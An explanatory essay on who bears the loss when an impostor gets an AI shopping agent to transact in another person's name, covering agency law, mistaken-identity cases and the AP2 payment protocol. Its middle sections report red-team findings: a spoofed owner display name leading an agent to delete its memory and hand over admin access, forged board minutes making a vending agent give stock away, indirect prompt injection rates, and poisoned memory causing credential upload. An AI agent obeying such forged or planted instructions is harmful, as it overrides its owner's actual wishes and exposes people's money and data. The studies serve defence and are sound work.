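# Who bears the loss when an AI agent transacts for an impersonated principal

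## The problem: a forged instruction and two innocent parties

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on a person's behalf, and in late 2026 those actions include buying and selling. An impostor can pose as somebody else, get an AI agent to make a deal in that person's name, and disappear with the goods or the money. The impersonated owner, who never agreed to anything, and the counterparty, who believed the deal was with the owner, are both innocent. The law has to decide which of them takes the loss, or whether it should fall on somebody else, such as the agent provider (the company that runs the AI agent and vouches for whom it acts). English judges know the general problem well, and Lord Justice Roskill called it "all too familiar" in a dispute over hire-purchase goods that Estates Gazette reported.

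Three invented cases show where the difficulty lies.

1. An impostor gets an AI agent to order cameras for €4,000 on Ana's account at Ben's shop. Ben ships them to the impostor.
2. An impostor gets an AI agent to sell Ana's internet domain name, worth €30,000, to Ben. Ben pays the impostor.
3. The impostor from case 1 resells the cameras to Cleo for €2,500. Cleo suspects nothing.

In each case the impostor relies on forged authority, using a stolen account, a counterfeit credential or a false message to make it appear that Ana permitted the deal.

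### Three questions that need separate answers

Deciding who loses means answering three questions: whether Ana owes Ben €4,000 for the cameras, whether Ana still owns the domain name, and whether Ben can get the cameras, or their value, back from Cleo. A different body of law governs each question, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others. Ana may owe nothing while Cleo keeps the cameras, in which case Ben has lost his stock and has no one to collect payment from. In case 2, a court could hold that Ana never made a contract with Ben and still leave the domain name with him, if the register's rules make his entry final.

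Whether Ana owes anything depends on agency law, which calls the person on whose behalf someone acts the principal. A deal binds a principal who permitted it, but Ana gave no permission. A deal can also bind a principal who only made it look as though they had given permission, which lawyers call apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a set of US teaching notes, uses the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. The third party must reasonably believe that the actor has authority, and the belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning Ana's own words or conduct. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, apparent agency can never arise "solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

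Under that instruction, Ben would have to prove that Ana caused his belief, that he relied on it to his detriment, and that his reliance was reasonable. He can easily show that he lost something by relying on the order, but showing that Ana caused his belief is much harder because everything he saw in case 1 came from the impostor. His best argument is that Ana's opening an account at the shop, or connecting an AI agent to it, counts as her conduct.

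Kleinberger (2011), a US textbook author, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as a go-between. So the AI agent in case 1 is not legally Ana's agent, and neither is the impostor, whom she has never met. A court would have to either treat the software as a tool and ask who was using it, or extend the rules on apparent authority to software by analogy.

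Land registration is the closest comparison for whether Ana keeps her asset. A land register, like the registry that records domain names, is a list of who holds what, and a forger who gets the list changed can remove an owner from it. Some countries apply indefeasibility, the rule that a registered title stands even if the document behind it was defective. Under that rule, an owner can lose land through a signature somebody else wrote, a result contract law alone would never produce. Land statutes do not govern domain names, so the comparison is only an analogy, though a close one.

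### The cases in which nobody sued the impersonated person

The mistaken-identity cases determine whether Ben can recover the cameras from Cleo, but not whether Ana has to pay. Lawyers tend to turn to these cases whenever one person pretends to be another, and it would be easy to assume that they settle both questions.

The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003). Kwiatkowski's *Fraudulent deals on wheels* gives the facts. In June 1996 an impostor went to a Leicester car dealer to get a Mitsubishi Shogun priced at £22,250. He posed as Durlabh Patel, a real person, and produced Mr Patel's genuine driving licence. The dealer passed the details to a finance company, which checked the real Mr Patel's credit and let the car go on hire purchase. The impostor sold it to Mr Hudson and disappeared. Litigation Letter's *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* adds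 that Mr Patel knew nothing about any of this. Nobody sued him, and the dispute was between the finance company and Mr Hudson. Mr Hudson lost because the Lords held, by three to two, that he had not acquired good title.

The older cases follow the same pattern:

- In a case from the 1870s, *Cundy v Lindsay*, the linen manufacturers Lindsay sent 250 dozen cambric handkerchiefs to an impostor posing as the respectable firm of Blenkiron. They sued Cundy, who had bought the handkerchiefs from the impostor.
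- In 1918 a man calling himself Sir George Bullough took a ring from a jeweller against a worthless cheque and pawned it. The jeweller sued the pawnbroker.
- Some fifty years later a man who signed as the actor Richard Greene bought a car with a bad cheque. The seller sued the person who bought it next.
- In a Scottish case of 1907, one Alexander Telford claimed to be the son and agent of James Wilson, who had good credit, and so obtained two cows without paying. The seller recovered them from the man to whom Telford had resold them.

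The Scottish case is the closest to an AI agent with forged authority, because the impostor posed as a go-between for an absent principal. But Wilson was not a party to that dispute, and Blenkiron, Bullough and Greene were not parties to theirs. These judgments can help decide between Ben and Cleo, but they contain no ruling on whether Ana must pay Ben.

### Void, voidable and the later buyer

Cleo's claim to the cameras depends first on whether the impostor had any title to pass on to her. Under the nemo dat rule, found in section 21 of the UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979, nobody can pass on a better title than they have. If a thief sells a stolen bicycle, even an honest buyer does not become its owner. The section makes an exception where the owner's conduct prevents them from denying that the seller had authority to sell.

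Under another exception, in section 23, a buyer who acts in good faith and without notice of the defect gets a good title even if the seller's title was voidable, as long as nobody had yet cancelled it. So the result depends on whether the deal between Ben and the impostor was void or voidable. A void deal never had effect, so the cameras would have been Ben's all along, and Cleo would have to return them or pay their value. A voidable deal has effect until the deceived party cancels it, so Cleo would keep the cameras if she bought them before Ben cancelled.

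English law treats a crook's lie about his "attributes" differently from a lie about his "identity", a distinction that Lord Nicholls, one of the two dissenting judges in *Shogun*, called "unconvincing". He compared two frauds. In an 1897 case, a crook ordered brass rivet wire from the manufacturer King's Norton on writing paper that described a large factory and several depots. King's Norton sent the wire, was never paid, and could not recover anything from the innocent firm that bought it next. The crook had lied about his own standing, which made the contract voidable. In *Cundy v Lindsay*, the crook used an existing firm's name, so the contract was void, and Cundy, who had paid honestly, had to pay again. Both crooks were pretending to be creditworthy, and it is hard to see why Cundy deserved worse treatment than the firm that bought the wire.

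In New York, by contrast, section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code protects a good-faith buyer for value even if the original seller "was deceived as to the identity of the purchaser". So whether Cleo keeps the cameras may depend on which country's law applies.

These rules serve two conflicting aims. One is to protect ownership, so that nobody loses their property without agreeing to part with it. The other is to protect transactions, so that an honest buyer can rely on a purchase without investigating the seller's whole history. Every buyer has an interest in both, because a buyer becomes an owner as soon as the sale goes through. Ben wants the law to protect transactions in case 2, where he is the honest buyer, but he wants it to protect ownership in case 3, where he is the owner looking for his cameras.

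### Forged authority and exceeded authority

Most writing on AI agents and payments covers agents that overspend or buy the wrong thing for a real owner, not agents that act on a forged instruction. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday that books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from the US law firm Goodwin, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* discusses subscription upgrades that nobody asked for under UK law.

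Another US firm, FBT Gibbons, explicitly distinguishes "misauthorized" purchases, where the principal delegated something to a genuine agent but disputes the result, from plain fraud through hijacked credentials or a spoofed agent. It considers misauthorized purchases the hard cases, and says that with fraud "familiar intuitions return quickly".

The familiar intuition that Ana did not authorise the deal is correct, but it doesn't settle whether Ben, the agent provider or a payment network has to absorb the €4,000. It also doesn't settle Cleo's position.

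Arguments about agents that exceed their authority also apply poorly to forgery. If Ana's own agent books the wrong weekend, she chose the agent, set its budget, could have set tighter limits, and ends up with the flights, so there is at least a case for holding her to the booking. If an impostor forges her authority, she gave no instruction and receives nothing. In US payment law, too, authorisation depends on something the customer did. Goodwin explains that the rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts presume a transfer is authorised if the consumer furnished credentials for an agent to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. If the credentials were stolen, the consumer did not furnish them, and the presumption has no basis.

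Ana may have a genuine AI agent with access to her card, and an impostor may send it a false message that she wants cameras. This borderline case still involves forged authority, because Ana never gave the instruction. Coyle discusses a similar case, in which a fraudster deceives an AI agent into paying the fraudster, and warns that UK law may still class the payment as authorised. In that case the criminal receives the money, whereas Ben is innocent and has sent out real cameras, so refunding Ana can simply move the loss to him.

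### What AI agents can buy in late 2026

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents pay online shops by card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) names American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. Users access the wallet through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents. For now, it is available only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible US-issued cards.

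Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes how a purchase works. The user stores a card once, then reviews the items, price and card for each order and approves it with a face scan, fingerprint or similar security check. The card network then creates a stand-in number, with its own security code and expiry date, and bills the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number. OpenAI warns that fraud filters may still flag legitimate purchases, and Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers ban AI agents altogether.

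With this design, an impostor who wants to use Ana's wallet has to pass a security check for every order. The check on each order may be temporary. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Wagman thinks that approval of every purchase will not and should not last, since an agent that has to ask each time is only "a faster checkout button". Once users approve a standing instruction instead of each purchase, one forged instruction could cover many purchases, and Ana might not see any of them until the bill came.

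Part of the industry's response is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what an AI agent is permitted to buy or pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates. Wagman writes that a signature can prove what was authorised. But when an impostor is involved, it shows only that someone, possibly the impostor, used Ana's signing key. This key is the secret number that produces her digital signature.

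ChatGPT Wallet is a way to pay, so it covers purchases like the one in case 1. The sale in case 2 needs no wallet, since an AI agent logged in to Ana's account with the company that manages her domain name could be enough.

### Six answers

The law could deal with forged authority in six main ways. Some can be combined, because if Ana is spared the loss, the law must still settle who pays instead.

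1. The deal never binds the impersonated owner, because Ana consented to nothing.
2. A deal that passed the agreed checks stands, so that Ben can rely on an agent whose credentials he verified.
3. Whoever dealt with the impostor bears the loss, since that person had the chance to find out who was really on the other side.
4. The careless party pays, whether Ana left her account open to theft or Ben ignored a warning sign.
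5. The agent provider pays, because it vouched that the agent was acting for Ana.
6. Public funds, insurers and payment networks spread the loss, so that no single victim has to carry all of it.

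## How an impostor gets an AI agent to act in someone else's name

An impostor who wants Ben's cameras at Ana's expense has four ways to make an AI agent's order look like hers:

1. Take over Ana's real account, or copy her signing key.
2. Create a counterfeit agent or credential in Ana's name.
3. Send Ana's real agent a message that seems to come from Ana.
4. Plant text that Ana's agent reads while it works, for example on a web page or in an email.

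Several of the six answers depend on who could have noticed the fraud, which varies with the impostor's method. Ana can protect her password, but she can do nothing about an agent she has never heard of. Whether Ben can notice the fraud depends on what an AI agent has to show him when it places an order.

### A purchase under Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that merchants could check an AI agent's permission to buy. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Its specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

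- The shopping agent finds goods, builds the order and makes the purchase.
- The trusted surface is the screen that shows Ana what she is about to approve and collects her consent. It must run ordinary fixed code, with no language model involved.
- The credential provider, such as a wallet company, holds Ana's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
- The merchant is Ben.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money for Ben.

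One company may fill several roles. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a provider that runs both the shopping agent and the trusted surface. The same company would then run both Ana's agent and the screen where she approves its purchases.

AP2 records permission in two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and Ben checks it. The payment mandate covers what the agent may spend, and the credential provider, the card network and Ben's payment processor check it. Each kind can be open or closed.

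| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout | The shops and items Ana allows | One finished order from one shop |
| Payment | Limits, such as a maximum amount, a list of payees or a total budget | One exact amount to one payee for that order |

In a buyer-present purchase, Ana approves the finished order herself. Following the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, a genuine order for cameras would go like this:

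1. Ana's shopping agent fills a cart at Ben's shop, and Ben's system signs the cart.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows Ana the drafts. She approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the trusted surface signs both with the user's signing key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card details.
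5. The agent gives Ben the token and the checkout mandate. Ben checks the mandate against the cart he signed and starts the payment.
6. Ben's payment processor checks the payment mandate and signs a payment receipt, and Ben signs a checkout receipt.

Both mandates contain a short code computed from Ben's signed cart, so nobody can use a mandate for one cart to pay for another.

In a buyer-absent purchase, Ana approves limits instead of an order. She might allow one camera under €1,500 from any of three shops and then close the app. The trusted surface signs open mandates that contain her limits and the agent's public key, the shareable number that matches the agent's signing key. This ties the mandates to her agent, because no other agent can produce a matching signature. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself. Ben receives the open and closed checkout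 mandates together and must check that the order stays within Ana's limits.

AP2 has some safeguards against misuse of an open mandate. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample open mandates in the documentation last an hour. Ben can also return an error that brings Ana back to approve the order herself. AP2 lets the merchant, the card issuer or the credential provider demand a further security check.

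### What a signature shows the merchant

To verify a signature, Ben's software checks the message and signature against the signer's public key. This doesn't identify who used the signing key, so if an impostor copies Ana's key, the impostor's signatures pass exactly as hers do. Ana's fingerprint check doesn't help Ben either, because it happens at the trusted surface before anyone signs, and he receives only the result.

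*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026), the main security analysis of version 0.2, assumes that nobody can break the cryptography. It still catalogues 48 threats, nine of which make an act appear to come from the wrong signer. Malware may copy a key from a device, or an attacker may guess a poorly generated key. A hijacked approval screen may show Ana a harmless order while she signs a different mandate. Where an attacker controls a key, Aviv and colleagues write, "a valid signature proves only that the relevant key was used".

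Sometimes the signing key isn't Ana's. AP2 lets the merchant verify a mandate either with a credential that belongs to the user or with a list of agent providers the merchant trusts. Under the second arrangement, the agent provider signs with its own key, so Ben has no signature from Ana, only the provider's statement that she approved. If Ana has no credential that Ben's software can verify, he must either trust the provider's signature or refuse the order.

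The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a checkout standard that works with AP2, offers merchants the same two kinds of key. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation carry a key labelled as the agent provider's, so this arrangement is not unusual. Aviv and colleagues treat trust in the provider as a security requirement. Without a valid user credential, a mandate represents the user's permission only if the merchant trusts the provider responsible for the approval screen. AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but leaves the payment networks to decide who pays.

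### Taking over the owner's account or signing key

An impostor who controls Ana's account can pass Ben's and the payment companies' checks because the account, the card and the mandates are all real. As with ChatGPT Wallet, the damage the impostor can do depends on whether Ana approves each order or has allowed buyer-absent purchases.

Ana might notice a login alert, an unexpected approval request, or an order confirmation. She might also approve the impostor's request without reading it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, predicts that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of permission requests and start approving them by reflex.

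Ben sees little that would reveal the impostor. A new delivery address or an unusually large order might make him suspicious, but honest customers also move house and buy expensive cameras. He may not know that software placed the order because, as South points out, agents often act indistinguishably from their users.

The agent provider is usually best placed to detect an account takeover, because it can see a login from a new device, a changed password and a large order ten minutes later, and compare them with Ana's habits. A copied signing key is harder for it to detect, because the impostor can sign mandates on another computer without using the provider's systems. The provider's own key is more useful to a thief than Ana's, because it could be used to impersonate any customer whose mandates the provider signs.

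Stolen keys are not among the eight threats that Aviv and colleagues rated as high risk. This is weak evidence about how often key theft happens, because half of each score measures how much an AI agent's own features, such as its autonomy and use of tools, amplify the attack, and a stolen key works without any AI. They also tested the threats on a system they built, since no complete public AP2 deployment was available.

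An impostor who obtains a mandate that Ana has already signed may not need the key. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) simulated attackers who submitted genuine mandates a second time or redirected them to another merchant. Checking the signature and expiry date stopped none of these attacks, but adding a check that let each mandate work only once and only for its intended purpose stopped them all. The experiment predates version 0.2, which added defences against reuse, though Aviv and colleagues still include reuse among their 48 threats. A repeated mandate is one of the few signs of fraud that the merchant's side can detect automatically, provided somebody records which mandates have been used.

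Ben's further difficulty is that Ana may be lying. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists two threats that would look alike to him: an impostor who presents the credentials of somebody else's agent, and an owner who denies responsibility for what their own agent did.

### Creating a counterfeit agent or credential

An impostor can open a new account in Ana's name with an agent provider without touching her existing ones. Ana then has no sign of the fraud until a bill or a debt collector's letter arrives. Mr Patel was in the same position in the *Shogun* case.

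AP2 blocks the simplest version of this fraud, in which the impostor signs a mandate with an invented key, because Ben's software has no reason to trust that key. The impostor therefore needs to be accepted as Ana by a provider that Ben already trusts. This happens at sign-up, before AP2's checks begin, and AP2's examples assume that enrolment has already taken place. AP2 can then pass the false identity from the provider to the merchant unchanged.

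The agent provider is best placed to catch the impersonation because it sees the identity documents, the name on the card and any existing account for the same person. Ben can refuse providers he doesn't know and compare the delivery address with the card's billing address. Beyond that, he depends on how carefully the provider checked.

Copied credentials also cause a problem when agents pass work to other agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, a receiving agent cannot tell the legitimate principal from an impostor who holds a copy of the credential, unless the credential is tied to one running copy of the software. The review concludes that a valid credential is necessary but not sufficient for genuine authority. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

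Even the platform's records may not show who was responsible. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a store shared a set of software tools with a competitor and with the credential provider. The competitor used the tools to make unauthorized requests, which the credential provider acted on. The platform signed every request, so only the platform appeared in the log.

An impostor can also impersonate a merchant. Agents find one another through short files that list an agent's identity, address and abilities, and the standard doesn't require anyone to sign these files. An impostor could use an unsigned file to pose as Ben and collect Ana's money. Ana's authority would still be genuine, because she did want to buy something.

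Ramil and colleagues propose tying each agent's identity to its software, its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a responsible human. They support the design with formal proofs but report no trial in real commerce, and it depends on someone first linking the agent to the right human.

### Sending the agent a message that seems to come from the owner

In this fraud, the agent and its credentials are genuine, and only the instruction is false. The clearest test is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty AI researchers had two weeks to try to break six AI agents with access to email, file storage and the chat service Discord.

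One of the researchers kept asking an agent for sensitive information, and it refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", the name of the agent's owner, and tried again in the same channel. The agent refused again because the researcher's permanent Discord user ID hadn't changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier refusals and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and it let the researcher reassign administrative access.

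The researchers looked for failures and didn't measure how often they occur, so the study shows only that an agent can detect an impostor in one place and obey them in another. They suggest storing the owner's permanent ID number in the agent's standing instructions. This would have exposed the false Chris on Discord, but other services may not have an equally stable identifier.

Forged documents can work as well as a false name. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent, Claudius, run a vending machine in its newsroom, with power to order stock and set prices. A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. According to the Journal's account, reprinted in December 2025 by the Greek newspaper To Vima, a reporter showed Claudius a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring fun to the Journal's staff. She also showed it fake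 board minutes suspending Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, both agents accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

Anthropic, whose model ran Claudius, and its partner Andon Labs suggested that a long record of messages may have crowded out the agent's original instructions. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. The trial invited mischief, with nearly 70 journalists in the chat, so it is a poor guide to how often such forgeries would succeed elsewhere. The supervising agent provided little protection because it relied on the same forged documents as the agent it supervised.

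Other tests point the same way:

- *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, named the wrong person as the sender of a message. In a workplace chat, Anthropic's coding agent attributed an attacker's post to the administrator. Ana's inbox might show the true sender while her agent reports a different one.
- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In one of their attacks, a fabricated email thread implied that the user had given approval, and the agent sent confidential data to the attacker.
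- *Aegis* (2026) tested AI voice agents against callers who tried to get past identity checks. Human callers succeeded more often than synthetic voices, apparently because they were better at improvising.

The voice tests matter for case 2 because an impostor who wants Ana's domain name could skip her agent and call the company that manages the name, where an AI agent may answer the phone.

When the false message goes to Ana's own agent, Ben has almost no chance of noticing, because he is dealing with her real agent. It presents real credentials and, under a buyer-absent mandate, a properly signed order within her limits. Ana might spot the message if she checks her agent's history, but the false Chris chose a private channel. The agent provider decides how an agent recognises its owner, so it could require a permanent ID or a fresh confirmation for anything costly. Some agents have no provider,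 though. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can run themselves, in which case the owner chooses these settings.

### Planting text that the agent reads while it works

An agent that reads web pages, emails or files for Ana may treat a sentence in them as an instruction from her. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

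Chen and colleagues found much higher rates, from about 25% for the most resistant agent system to 55.7% for the least resistant. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the competition counted every attempt, including the clumsy ones, while Chen and colleagues used attacks that an automated system had already refined. Shopping and payment services were also harder to attack than email and chat.

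A low success rate is less reassuring when an impostor can keep trying. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so a 0.5% success rate would produce about five successes in a thousand attempts. The contestants had an advantage over real criminals, though, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their text.

Planted text can also take effect much later. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes a test on an OpenClaw agent in which the attacker added a web address to the owner's stored profile. When a later request mentioned the owner's backup location, the agent uploaded credentials to the attacker's address. It still classed the upload as sensitive but treated the destination as one the owner had approved.

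Not all planted text amounts to forged authority. Ana may ask for a camera, and a dishonest merchant's product description may steer her agent towards the wrong one. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested three attacks of this kind on AP2's own sample software in September 2026:

| What the merchant's text caused | Success rate | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
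| The agent looked up another user's payment details | 90% | 50 |
| The signed cart differed from what the shop had displayed | 56% | 50 |
| The agent recommended a more expensive product because of a false claim, for example about stock | 73.3% | 90 |

The study assumes an honest user and a malicious merchant, so it shows how a buyer can end up with a validly signed purchase they didn't want. It doesn't measure impersonation. The payment-details attack comes closest to impersonation because it exposes a second person who took no part in the purchase, but nobody forges that person's consent. The success rates are high partly because the researchers kept rewording the attack text. Their first wording of the payment-details attack succeeded 32% of the time.

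The false-claim attack's success rate varied widely by model. It succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across seventeen Google models, but in only 1.2% of trials with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Spending limits helped against other manipulations. In tests by Louck and colleagues, a list of allowed payees rejected all 634 carts that sent money to the wrong place, and a price ceiling caught all 534 inflated prices.

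Ana is unlikely to notice planted text, because she usually sees only the agent's final reply, and reading the full record of its actions would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Ben can look for planted text on his own pages, such as an instruction hidden in a customer review. But if the text was in an email or on another site, he sees only an order that passes his checks. The agent provider can examine what the agent read and did, and it chooses the model and the default limits. AP2's designers don't expect agents to resist every planted instruction and rely on those limits to contain the damage, but their sample agent for buyer-present purchases sets no limits.

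## The view that the impersonated owner is never bound

On this view, Ana is not bound in any of these frauds, because she gave no instruction. She owes nothing for the cameras in case 1 and keeps the domain name in case 2, however good the forgery was and however many automatic checks it passed.

People become bound to pay a price or give up property by agreeing to it. If a forged order could make Ana owe €4,000, any stranger could put her in debt to a shop she had never heard of. Being careful wouldn't protect her, since she can do nothing about a counterfeit agent.

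Ben is just as innocent, but he chose to take orders from software, decided which providers to trust, and shipped the cameras. He could have refused. In March 2026 a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. According to FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* (2026), the court held that a user's permission does not override a merchant's express ban on an AI shopping agent. The ruling concerned hacking law and isn't final, but it supports the idea that a merchant who lets agents in has made a choice. The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *The Next AI Frontier*, expects merchants to block many AI agents until there is a reliable way to prove authorisation. Ana has no comparable way to stop impostors from using her name.

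English, American, German and Indian law all accept this view as a general rule, but each makes an exception when the owner's own conduct led the counterparty to believe that the owner had permitted the deal. India's exception is in section 237 of the Contract Act 1872 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

### What the owner must have done

The standard English account of apparent authority comes from *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, a Court of Appeal decision of 1964. A property developer named Kapoor was a director of a company that had bought the Buckhurst Park estate to resell it. The company's rules allowed the board to appoint him managing director. It never did, but he ran the business as if it had. He hired a firm of architects, who were not paid, and by the time of the trial nobody knew where he was. The architects sued the company and won.

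In the extracts that Tax Management India reproduces, Lord Justice Diplock describes apparent authority as a relationship between the principal and the counterparty, to which "the agent is a stranger". It arises from something the principal communicates to the counterparty. He set four conditions for holding a company to a contract that its agent had no actual authority to make:

1. Somebody represented to the counterparty that the agent had authority to make a contract of that kind.
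2. Whoever made the representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the matters the contract concerned.
3. The representation induced the counterparty to make the contract.
4. The company's constitution did not prevent it from making the contract or from delegating the power to make it.

The condition about the constitution applies only to companies, and later UK legislation removed most of its force. The other three also apply to Ana, but because she manages her own affairs, the representation has to come from her or from somebody she allowed to speak for her.

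Conduct can count as a representation. Kapoor's fellow directors made one by knowingly letting him act as managing director. The UK Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a state in 2023, when it held that Ukraine's finance minister had apparent authority to issue government debt. The president, the cabinet and the minister had all taken part in the steps leading up to the borrowing, and the trustee on the other side could see that they were acting together.

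An agent's own assurance that it has authority does not create that authority. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a vice-president of Mundogas who was arranging the sale of a ship told the buyers that his superiors had approved a three-year charter of the ship back to Mundogas. His superiors had not approved it, and the buyers knew that he had no general power to agree such a charter himself. The House of Lords held that the charter did not bind Mundogas. If a person's own assurance were enough, requiring authority would protect nobody, since every fraudster claims to have it.

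The owner is still not bound if a second unauthorised person vouches for the first. In one appeal in the Gibraltar Law Reports, the court set aside an order enforcing a contract, partly because a man who held no office with the appellant had no authority to present somebody else as its agent.

Forged documents raise the same problem. In *Ruben v Great Fingall Consolidated* (1906), a company secretary who wanted to borrow money for himself forged two directors' signatures on a share certificate, added the company's real seal, and offered the certificate as security. The House of Lords treated the certificate as a nullity, and the company was not liable on it even though the seal was real and people had relied on it. This suggests that a merchant who relies on a genuine signing key in a thief's hands may not be protected either. The comparison is limited because the Lords saw a company secretary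 as little more than a clerk, whereas in 1971 the Court of Appeal recognised that a modern secretary has apparent authority to make ordinary administrative contracts.

### The American rules on apparent authority, estoppel and ratification

The American test, in section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, requires the counterparty's reasonable belief to be traceable to the principal. It covers "an agent or other actor", so the person who made the deal need not have been the principal's agent.

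The requirement that the belief come from the principal is hard to apply to online orders. FBT Gibbons points out that a merchant may see only a request from an agent that a platform recognises, and not the user's instructions. Ben's belief then depends largely on signals the platform chose to send. He would have to argue that Ana adopted those signals as her own by choosing the platform.

Section 2.05 covers estoppel, the rule that stops people from denying something they led others to believe. It can make Ana liable even if she never indicated that anyone had authority. Ben must have been justified in believing that the deal was hers, and must have changed his position because of that belief, for example by shipping the cameras. Ana must also have caused his belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. English law doesn't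 separate estoppel from apparent authority so sharply. In *Freeman & Lockyer*, Lord Justice Pearson explained the company's liability as an estoppel.

Suppose Ana receives Ben's order confirmation on Monday, realises that somebody has used her name, and does nothing. Ben ships the goods on Thursday. Ana had no part in making the deal, but she could have prevented the loss with one email, so a rule that never made her liable would be hard to defend here. The rule on careless conduct is less clear. If Ana leaves her password on a sticky note, she makes a fraud possible, but the impostor is the one who persuades Ben that the order is hers.

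Ana can also adopt the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under the Restatement she must know the material facts, and she can ratify through conduct, for instance by keeping cameras that she knows somebody ordered in her name. English law is stricter about forgery. In *Brook v Hook* (1871), a man promised to honour a £20 note on which his brother-in-law had forged his signature, and the court held that he could not ratify it. German law lets the impersonated person approve the deal. Under section 177 of the German Civil Code, the counterparty can demand a decision, and two weeks' silence counts as a refusal.

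### Counterfeit agents and stolen accounts

Ana's case is easiest when the agent is counterfeit. She did not create it, connect it to anything or know that it existed, so she made no representation to Ben. The provider that accepted the impostor as Ana told Ben something false, but she never allowed that provider to speak for her. She also did not carelessly cause his belief, unless she did something that helped the impostor pass the provider's checks.

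A stolen account is a harder case, because Ana did open it. The closest precedent is *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, on contractual liability for the misuse of an eBay account. On 3 March 2008 somebody used a woman's password-protected account to offer the complete furnishings of a bar and bistro, starting at €1. The next day a man entered a maximum bid of €1,000. The listing disappeared a day later, while he was the highest bidder. He valued the furnishings at €33,820, subtracted his bid, and sued the account holder for €32,820.

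The court worked from the finding that her fiancé had posted the listing while she was staying with her mother. He had come across her login details by chance and had not told her. Bidders would have taken her to be the seller, even though the listing gave his email address and mobile number. The judges therefore applied the rules on unauthorised representatives by analogy. On that approach the sale could bind her only if she had given him authority, approved the sale afterwards, or met the conditions for one of two German forms of apparent authority:

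- *Duldungsvollmacht* (authority by toleration) applies when the owner knowingly lets somebody act for them. She had known nothing about the listing.
- *Anscheinsvollmacht* (authority by appearance) applies when the owner didn't know but could have discovered and prevented the conduct with proper care, and the counterparty could assume that the owner knew and approved. It normally requires conduct that has gone on for some time or happened repeatedly. Her fiancé had used the account once.

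The bidder argued that the owner should be liable because she had not protected her login. The same court had accepted a similar argument in copyright and trade mark cases, but refused to extend it to contracts. It held that German statute law puts the risk of missing authority on the person who deals with the supposed representative. The owner's carelessness moves that risk to her only if the counterparty also had good reason to think that she knew and approved.

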